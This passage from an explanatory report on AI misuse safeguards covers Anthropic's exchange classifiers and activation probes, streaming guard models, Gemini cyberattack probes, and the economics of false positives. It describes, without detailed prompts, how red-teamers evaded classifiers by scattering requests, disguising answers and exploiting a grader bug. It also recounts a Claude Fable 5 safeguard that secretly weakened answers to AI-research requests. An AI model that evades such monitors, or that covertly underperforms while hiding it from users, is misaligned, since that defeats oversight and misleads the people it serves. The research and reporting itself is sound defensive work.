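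The demonstration was in some ways easier to beat than a real product. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when in practice it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them.

The testing also exposed weaknesses outside the classifiers. Many of the highest-scoring reports on the prototype exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough items on the rubric. One apparent universal jailbreak was actually a software bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that reliable infrastructure is a security requirement.

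### Judging the question and the answer together

Further testing of the two-classifier design revealed two general weaknesses. An attacker could split a request into harmless-looking pieces and scatter them through a longer text, where the input classifier would miss them. The attacker could also have the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to the output classifier, which did not see the prompt needed to understand it.

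These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker, because it answers less well when it has to handle a disguise. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. They find the size of the gap between the two worrying, since it suggests that attackers could develop disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

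An exchange classifier addresses both weaknesses by reading the answer alongside the prompt. To respond to a scattered request, the model usually has to put the pieces back together, and the classifier can catch the request at that point. If the answer is disguised, the prompt often explains how to read it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing input classifier worked well on the whole exchange without new training. It uses 50% more compute than the old pair of input and output classifiers because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

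A new round of red-teaming compared the two designs, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the same kind of grading. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers attacked some systems more than others, so the main measure is the number of vulnerabilities per query.

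Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design (about 18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier (about 8.8 per million, slightly less than half the older design's rate). The two systems guarded different Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifier.

### How much can two events tell us?

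A rate based on two events is very uncertain. If we assume vulnerabilities occur independently at a constant rate, the standard 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from about 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 226,000 queries gives a range of 1 to 32 vulnerabilities per million for the exchange classifier. The same calculation for the older design gives 10 to 32, which lies entirely within the exchange classifier's range.

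If the two designs were equally strong, we'd expect the exchange classifier to account for three or four of the 15 vulnerabilities, because it received about a quarter of the queries. It would account for two or fewer about 25% of the time by chance alone. The data are compatible with the exchange classifier having a vulnerability rate anywhere from a twentieth of the older design's rate to about twice the older design's rate.

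Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume that every query has the same independent chance of success. A tester may send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack, and the results depend heavily on a few skilled people and on which system they happened to work on.

Like the counts, some of the other evidence suggests that the exchange classifier is stronger. Four of the attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, and the testers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. However, the 100-hour figure comes from a single attack, which was still a universal jailbreak by this standard. The best reason to expect the exchange classifier to be stronger is that it has information the older classifiers lacked.

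### The two-stage cascade

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the main one. It checks all traffic and sends about 10% to the main classifier, which is fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and makes the final decision. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the main one. If running the main classifier on all traffic would take 100 units of compute, the first stage takes about 33 and the second stage, which reads a tenth of the traffic, takes about 10. The first stage therefore accounts for roughly 77% of the total.

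The complete system uses 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Updating the main classifier and making the software more efficient account for a factor of three, and the cascade accounts for the remaining factor of roughly two.

The table sets out the results for the three designs. The 95% ranges are calculated in the same way as above.

| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade |
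|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Red-teaming queries | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 |
| Vulnerabilities per million queries | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| 95% range | 10–32 | 1–32 | 3–21 |
| Cost relative to the older design | 100% | 150% | 27.8% |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% |

The cascade and the single exchange classifier have the same vulnerability rate, but the counts are too small to show that they are equally robust. Testers also found vulnerabilities in the cascade faster, in 33 hours on average. Their questions and rewards had changed by then, and they had sample questions with rubrics to practise on, which may have helped them.

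Both newer designs judge the whole exchange, so pooling their results gives a somewhat better test of whether that helps. Together they had 7 vulnerabilities in 795,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If all the systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would happen about 8% of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the whole exchange helps.

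No single attack in the bounty programme got the cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues say that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty counts are therefore useful for comparing designs against the same sort of attacker, but they are a poor guide to what a more skilled or better-equipped attacker could do, and a count of zero wouldn't mean no jailbreak existed.

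A later version, which Anthropic tested on live traffic, replaces the first stage with a probe that reads the generator's activations and uses even less compute.

### A topic filter followed by a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5 also use two tiers. Cunningham and colleagues describe the first as a fast classifier that decides only whether the content is about biology. Biology content then goes to a monitor that uses more compute, like the reasoning model in the OpenAI cascade described earlier. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for attacks directly.

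A small model can probably judge whether a text is about biology more reliably than whether it is part of an attack, because the first question is easier. But the monitor that uses more compute then also has to read harmless biology texts, such as students' homework. Topic alone isn't enough to decide what to block. OpenAI points out in its GPT-5 system card that a request in a field such as biology may be safe to answer in general terms but dangerous if the answer is detailed enough.

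The two designs should also miss different dangerous answers. OpenAI's would miss one that didn't look like biology, while Anthropic's would miss one that didn't look like an attack. Cunningham and colleagues red-teamed only their own design, so their results don't show which kind of first stage is better.

### Judging an unfinished text

Anthropic hasn't released its classifiers, so outside researchers work mostly with open guard models. Many of these now score answers as they are generated, and the hardest part of building one is deciding how to label a partial answer.

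Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of the Qwen Team's model, is trained on answers labeled token by token. Tokens before the answer becomes unsafe are labeled "safe", and tokens from that point on are labeled "unsafe" or "controversial". This avoids labeling the opening words unsafe because of what comes later, but it requires finding the exact token where each answer becomes unsafe, which takes a lot of work.

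A streaming filter also makes a great many decisions. When the researchers behind *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared several streaming filters, they counted an answer as unsafe if the filter triggered at any point. A single false alarm is then enough to condemn the whole answer. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors are independent. In a 600-token answer, the chance of at least one false alarm is

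1 − 0.999^600 ≈ 45%

To reduce false alarms, Qwen3Guard-Stream requires two consecutive unsafe predictions before it acts. If errors were independent, this would lower the chance of a false alarm in the example to about 0.06%. The true improvement would be much smaller, because neighbouring tokens share almost all of their context and errors therefore tend to come in runs. The rule delays a correct decision by only one token.

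Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, take a different approach with a filter called StreamGuard. It estimates where the text is heading. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, the training target is

v_t = (1/M) × Σ O(x, y₁ … y_t, continuation m), summed over m = 1 … M

M is the number of possible continuations, and O is a score from 0 to 1 that a safety classifier gives to each completed answer. In the main version, four language models write four continuations each, so M is 16. If 12 of the 16 were clearly harmful and the other 4 clearly harmless, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far contained nothing objectionable. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless.

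StreamGuard's prediction task is close to that of Sharma and colleagues' output classifier, which also predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. That classifier's label comes from the answer's actual ending, while StreamGuard averages over 16 endings. StreamGuard's targets are also attached to pieces of text rather than numbered tokens, so developers can reuse them for models that split text into tokens differently.

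Kavumba and colleagues tested the filters on 813 unsafe answers in which the Qwen Team had marked the sentence where the harm begins. They measured false positives on a separate set of harmless answers that share much of their vocabulary with harmful requests. The table compares the largest StreamGuard with two sizes of Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. B stands for billions of parameters.

| | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B |
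|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the end of the marked sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| Stopped later | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
| Never stopped | 4.9% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Average F1 on six other sets of answers | 81.9 | 80.4 | 81.0 |

StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the unsafe answers, compared with 7.9% for the Qwen model of the same size, and the two had about the same rate of false positives. But the smaller Qwen model beat the larger one on most of these measures, and StreamGuard's lead over the smaller model is about half as big.

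It is hard to know how much of the lead comes from forecasting, because the two filters started from different base models and learned from different data. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard partly on the official training portions of several datasets that they also used for testing, which tends to help a model match how those datasets are labelled. A Qwen3Guard model scored the continuations, so StreamGuard also learned from the scores of the model family it was compared with.

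Another limitation of the timing test is that it contains few answers that begin harmlessly and turn harmful much later, which are the ones that should benefit most from a forecast. In 91% of the 813 answers, the marked sentence was the first one, so most of the answers were harmful almost from the start.

Kavumba and colleagues also varied how they combined the 16 scores, and found that stopping more unsafe answers in time meant wrongly flagging more harmless ones. When they used the highest score instead of the average, so that one bad continuation was enough to trigger the filter, it stopped 95.1% of unsafe answers in time but wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless ones. With the lowest score, it stopped only 82.5% of unsafe answers in time and wrongly flagged 4.1% of harmless ones. The results also depended on which models wrote the continuations, as the filter stopped 93.8% of unsafe answers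 in time with a single Llama model and 85.9% with a single Qwen model.

Filters still judge better when they read the finished answer. On the six sets of answers, the version of Qwen3Guard that waits for the end has an average F1 of 83.6, compared with 80.4 for the streaming version of the same size. Speed is less of an obstacle, since the filters that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The slowest took almost as long as an 8-billion-parameter Llama model takes to write one token, but less than a tenth as long as a 70-billion-parameter model takes.

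## Can a filter read the generator's internal activity instead of its text?

In the two-stage cascade, a small language model still had to read all the traffic, which took most of the compute. An activation probe can do the same job with almost no extra compute. Google and OpenAI have put such probes into their products, and Anthropic has tested one on a month of live traffic.

### A weighted sum at every token

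At each token, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the generator's activations, of which there are several thousand per layer, and adds a constant:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The total z_t is a logit, a score that can take any value. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns it into a probability of harm. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes 95% and −3 becomes 5%.

Suppose a toy model has three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe has weights 1.5, 0.5 and −2 and a constant of −1. The logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which means a 62% chance of harm. A real probe does the same sum with far more numbers. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, join the activations of every layer into one long list.

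A sum this simple can work only if harmful and harmless texts differ along some fixed direction in activation space, and they largely do. In *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026), linear probes identified harmful requests with an AUC above 0.9 before the model wrote anything. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes that read only an early layer or only a final one reached about 0.9.

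Cunningham and colleagues compare the computation needed for a probe and a separate filter, using Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as the generator. They count 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A probe on all the layers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

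### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

A probe that judges each token separately raises many false alarms, because one odd token can produce a very high logit. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_t₋₁ + … + z_t₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 8, that one token alone would give a 99.97% chance of harm, but the average logit of −2.3 gives 9%. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the average is still 2, so the probe still responds to sustained harmful content. Much shorter or much longer windows let more attacks through. Once the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

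Averaging doesn't solve the earlier problem of shared openings. If "Many household cleaners contain" begins both an answer that gives safety advice and one that gives dangerous instructions, ordinary training still pushes the filter's estimated chance of harm for those harmless words towards 50%.

The solution is to give each token a different weight in the loss:

w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ), summed over all tokens s in the text

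The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose the opening words of the harmful answer have an average logit of −4 and the dangerous instructions have an average logit of 2. Each token of the instructions then has about 400 (e⁶) times the weight of a token in the opening. The opening is wrongly labelled harmful, but this error adds almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can keep scoring those words as harmless.

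In the answer that gives safety advice, a score of −4 throughout is correct and the loss is small. If a harmless phrase scores 3, it gets most of the weight and the loss is large, so training lowers its score. In effect, the probe has to give a high score to at least one stretch of each harmful text and to no stretch of a harmless one. This matches how a streaming filter works, since a single flag ends the answer.

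Each change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together reduced it most. The weighted loss also did better than the blend of current and highest scores that Sharma and colleagues used to train their output classifier.

### Probes against separate classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and compared it with the two external classifiers from their cascade, one smaller and one larger. The probe needed only about a quarter of the training data, and adding more didn't improve it. The test set was about 7,000 attempts by human red-teamers to get information on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the red-teamers had contributed to the training data. Each filter's threshold was set so that the filter refused 0.1% of WildChat.

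The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger one. About 1.4% of attacks got past it when it read every layer, and more did when it read fewer. This is much better than Anthropic's earlier result in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), though the tests weren't the same. In that paper, linear probes were about as good as a separate classifier 2% of the generator's size.

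The comparison makes the probe look slightly better than it is, because the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did. The equal refusal rates on WildChat don't reflect this difference, because most people there aren't asking about chemistry. The 1.4% may also be too low, since an attack counted as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point, even after some harmful text had appeared.

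The probe and the external classifiers tend to miss different attacks, so they are worth combining. Cunningham and colleagues measured how similarly each pair of filters ranked the attack attempts. The probe's ranking and the larger classifier's were less alike than those of the two external classifiers, although all three filters were trained on the same kind of data.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the larger classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either filter alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly, despite taking more compute. The gain from combining filters was measured directly, while the rankings are indirect evidence about errors. The measured gain is probably slightly too large, because the researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks on which they reported results. For the probe and the larger classifier,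 though, equal weights did almost as well.

In the same tests, a cascade that called the larger classifier only when the probe's score was high let through fewer attacks than that classifier did alone. It also used about a hundredth of the compute.

### The production system

The final design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe reads that model's activations throughout every exchange. When its score exceeds a threshold, an external classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 judges the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

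z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In the previous cascade, the second classifier alone determined the final decision. Here the probe's logit gets slightly more than half the weight in the final score. If the probe gives a logit of 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.75, so a confident probe can outweigh a weaker opposing score from the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, meaning that it scored real traffic but its verdicts didn't affect what users received. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 99% of the exchanges it received, which would have been false alarms if the probe had acted alone at that threshold.

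The table compares all four of Anthropic's designs. The compute figures are relative to the older filter, not to the generator.

| | Compute, relative to the older filter | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Share of real traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
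| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

We can reconstruct the 3.5% from the previous cascade. Its second stage read about 10% of the traffic and accounted for about 23% of the total of 27.8, or 6.4. If the second stage reads 5.5% of the traffic instead, 6.4 falls to 3.5. That is already the whole total, so the probe in the first stage adds too little to show up.

Anthropic estimates the extra compute at roughly 1% of the generator's for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0. But a system can need a lot of compute even if its first stage needs little. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring for the training and testing of its own models, in which activation classifiers also check every token. The classifiers escalate to automated investigators that examine the model's reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring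 takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

The production system flagged slightly more traffic than the two earlier designs. This may be because the probe flags harmless science more often, but the systems also guarded different models at different times.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The quickest discovery in each of the other systems took less time.

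A single event is too little to estimate the underlying rate precisely. The 95% range, calculated as for the other designs, runs from about 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million queries. If the production system were exactly as strong as the exchange classifier and the earlier cascade, a result at least this good would happen about half the time. Most of the evidence that adding the probe made the system more robust comes from the 7,000 recorded attacks. The red-teaming does strengthen the case for judging whole exchanges, which all three newer designs do. With the production system added to the earlier pooled comparison, the probability that chance alone would favour the newer designs this much falls from about 8% to about 4%.

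Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the one high-risk vulnerability produced answers at that level to at least six questions, so it would count as universal under a looser definition that Cunningham and colleagues also give, which requires such answers to only most questions.

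### Probes and very long inputs

A probe that works well on short texts can fail almost completely on long ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. At Google DeepMind, they built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that read only the user's input and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard for any filter to detect, because an attacker's request can look much like a network defender's, and both can look like ordinary programming.

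Most of the probes were trained on about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short, and tested on harmful requests placed in very long inputs made up mostly of code. The simplest probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

Averaging explains this. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens, each with a logit of 5, and every other token has a logit of −1. In a 400-token prompt, the average is 2 and the probe fires. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as if the request weren't there.

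An attention probe improves on this by learning which tokens matter and giving them more weight. If it gave each harmful token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request would dominate the short prompt but still have only about 3% of the total weight in the long one. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe has several sets of weights. It takes the highest token score under each set and adds these scores together. A long input therefore can't dilute a high score, and several versions missed fewer than 1% of long attacks. But a long input can have nearly a million tokens, which makes the probe more likely to find a misleading one. Three versions flagged 8%, 44% and 82% of long harmless inputs.

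The design they selected is a compromise that calculates an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Averaging prevents one odd token from triggering the filter, as the 16-token average does in Anthropic's probe, and taking the highest average means the rest of the input can't dilute a harmful passage. The table compares this design with the two older probes and with a prompted classifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions to judge the request.

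| | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Rolling-window probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten by a model missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
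| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long harmless prompts wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

No design was best on every test. The rolling-window probe solves most of the long-input problem but misses a quarter of attacks that build up over several turns, about twice as many as the prompted classifier misses. The training data contained only 41 such attacks, which may be part of the reason. The probe also misses 42% of attacks that a language model had rewritten as part of a story.

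The results depend on how an operator weights each kind of error. Kramár and colleagues combine the error rates into a weighted average, and when they set the thresholds, they count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. On this measure, the rolling-window probe has an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The paper claims at one point that a variant of the probe beats all the language models, but its results table lists that variant at 2.50%, a higher error than Flash or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The margins of error are wide, so it is fair to conclude that the probe performs about as well as the language models with far less compute.

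Another way to handle long inputs is to train the probe on them. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, and its overall error was 2.38%. But activations for inputs of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and arrived at one similar to MultiMax, which it had not been given. The best of these probes had an overall error of 2.53%, too close to the rolling-window probe's error to tell which is better.

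### Pairing a probe with a prompted classifier

Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade, but it routes requests differently from Anthropic's. The probe passes a request if its score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. Only the uncertain cases in between go to a prompted Gemini model.

A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting of the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Sending more requests to Flash eventually made the results worse, because the probe is right about some requests that Flash gets wrong. This fits Anthropic's finding that probes and text-reading classifiers make different mistakes, although most of the error ranges in the Gemini results overlap.

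Tillman and Mossing combined the two methods in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025). They give a model instructions for the monitoring task, then probe the resulting activations. They recommend this "prompted probing" for operators who can spare the extra computation, because it needs fewer training examples and generalizes well to new kinds of data.

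According to OpenAI, two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, run with activation classifiers that focus on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

### What limits a probe

A probe needs access to the generator's activations, which in practice means having the weights. A company that rents a model through an API receives only text, so it can't add its own probe. An external classifier can guard any model whose text it can read.

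A probe is also tied to one model, because its weights apply to particular positions in that model's lists of numbers. An unrelated model may have lists of a different length, and even when the lengths match, the same position can mean something else.

A probe can sometimes be reused on close relatives of the model it was trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to a chat model and a reasoning model derived from each. The reasoning models were made by training the base models on another model's worked solutions. The direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set.

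Geometry explains part of this, because a fixed probe still picks up cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups if the direction rotates by 30 degrees. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%. But AUC measures only whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones. An operator who reuses a probe would still need to check the threshold, since all the scores could have shifted together.

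What a probe detects is less clear. Anthropic compares its probe's signal to the model's "gut intuitions", but a probe will use any difference between the harmful and harmless examples in its training data, including vocabulary. *False Sense of Security* (Wang et al., 2025) found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. As Tsatsos recounts, word-counting classifiers did just as well, and both failed on new types of data.

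Tsatsos tested this with pairs of prompts that share alarming words, such as questions about how to kill a person and how to kill (stop) a Python process. On these, the probes beat a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. On a separate test set, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes were small and trained on 450 prompts, so the figures don't carry over to Anthropic's or Google's probes. The results are still a reason to test any probe on harmless prompts that sound alarming, and Anthropic's probe also had trouble with harmless science.

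Performance can also vary a lot between test sets. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small neural networks that read the activations of a Llama model had an F1 of 99% on one set of harmful content and 83% and 84% on two others.

Some kinds of harm may need their own probe. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies agents whose sequence of actions is dangerous although no single message is harmful. Guard models' verdicts missed this kind of risk, but the researchers could still detect it from internal activations. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content, so a linear probe for harmful content alone would barely detect it.

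Deliberate attacks remain the largest uncertainty. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than its final output. But Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. Developers can also undermine a probe by training the generator against it.

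## What does it take to run a filter in a public product?

The filter that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Most users would rarely notice a filter like that. But harmful exchanges are probably much rarer, so nearly everyone the filter stops has likely done nothing wrong.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a product handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. A flag rate of 0.05% gives 5,000 flags. If the filter catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges, the other 4,905 flags are false positives, and only 1.9% of flags are right. The general formula is

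share of flags that are right = (share of traffic that is harmful × share of harmful exchanges caught) / flag rate

Catching all 100 harmful exchanges a day would raise the share of flags that are right to only 2%. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless exchange in 105,000, compared with one in 2,000 now. The figure of 100 is invented, and a real operator wouldn't know the true number. If there were 1,000 harmful exchanges a day, with the same catch rate and flag rate, 19% of flags would be right.

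Suppose a higher threshold would produce 1,000 flags a day and catch 80 harmful exchanges. Compared with the lower threshold, it would flag 3,985 fewer harmless exchanges and miss 15 more harmful ones, a ratio of about 266 to 1. The lower threshold is therefore worth keeping only if a miss does more than about 266 times as much damage as a false positive. That is plausible if the miss could help someone make a weapon and the false positive delays a student by two minutes, but less plausible if the false positive makes a researcher lose her account. The right threshold depends on what the system does when the filter fires, and a milder response justifies a lower threshold.

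Human review of every flag is expensive. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags take about 417 hours, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts, and each reviewer would see about two real cases a day. Punishing accounts automatically is worse. Each month, a rule that suspended accounts after one flag would wrongly suspend about a quarter of users who send 20 exchanges a day. Requiring three flags would cut this to about 0.3% if false positives fell evenly on everyone, but some users get far more of them than others. A biology teacher, for example, may trigger a biology filter every day.

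Appeals have the same problem. Almost everyone who appealed would be honest, but an attacker could appeal too, and the reviewer would see the same ambiguous text that the filter flagged. An appeal helps most when it adds new information, such as who the user is and where they work.

Misses are harder to study than false positives because nobody complains about them. In the example, the filter passed 9,995,000 exchanges, 5 of which were harmful. A reviewer who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding even one harmful exchange. Operators therefore have to estimate the miss rate from staged attacks.

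### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but with extra filters. Anthropic announced filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). When a filter fired in one of Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user.

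The biology filter covered almost the whole subject. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because it was worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and because models had become better at practical science. In its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new weapon. It said this was much less clear than for earlier models, and thought Mythos could probably speed up a team that already had experts.

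Intent is also hard to infer from a biology question. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can present a dangerous task as this kind of work. Anthropic expected a more precise filter to take weeks or months to develop and chose to release the model to everyone else in the meantime.

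The argument for a low threshold is that a miss could be catastrophic, while a false alarm only gives the user a slightly worse answer. Zvi Mowshowitz defended the choice on similar grounds in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), arguing that users should compare Fable with having Opus all the time, since Anthropic was never going to offer them Mythos without filters.

Anthropic reported that the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they blocked biology almost entirely, including even basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus the day after the launch, but not the day after that. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

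### The invisible safeguard

Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the launch announcement and disclosed it on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure that trains them or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording. Fable would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, by adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behaviour, or by further training a small set of weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

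Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most likely to ignore the terms. Anthropic explained why it had kept the safeguard secret only afterwards, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. A visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. An invisible one can be narrower, and Anthropic could ship it quickly with very few false positives.

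Some critics objected to the restriction itself, whether or not users could see it. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hampering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and widen the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy supported the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried for scientists who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

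The secrecy angered a wider group. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he accepted the visible filters as consistent and within Anthropic's rights. He couldn't see why AI research didn't get a visible filter too, and concluded that the hidden measure had more to do with protecting Anthropic's market position. The LessWrong post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* pointed out that users can't report false positives they can't see, so Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it improve earlier filters. The safeguard could also grow in scope without outsiders noticing. The post's author spoke to several safety researchers who couldn't tell whether their work would trigger it and were reluctant to use Fable at all.

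That reluctance should count as part of the harm of a false positive. Mowshowitz argued that if a hidden safeguard is triggered by 0.03% of requests but users worry about 3% of them, it does more damage than a visible filter that fires on 0.3%.

By the evening of 10 June, Anthropic had apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Requests about frontier model development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other categories. Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives as a result, which is consistent with its explanation of the secrecy. Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully restore trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category, but Anthropic has kept it.

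### What the August retraining changed

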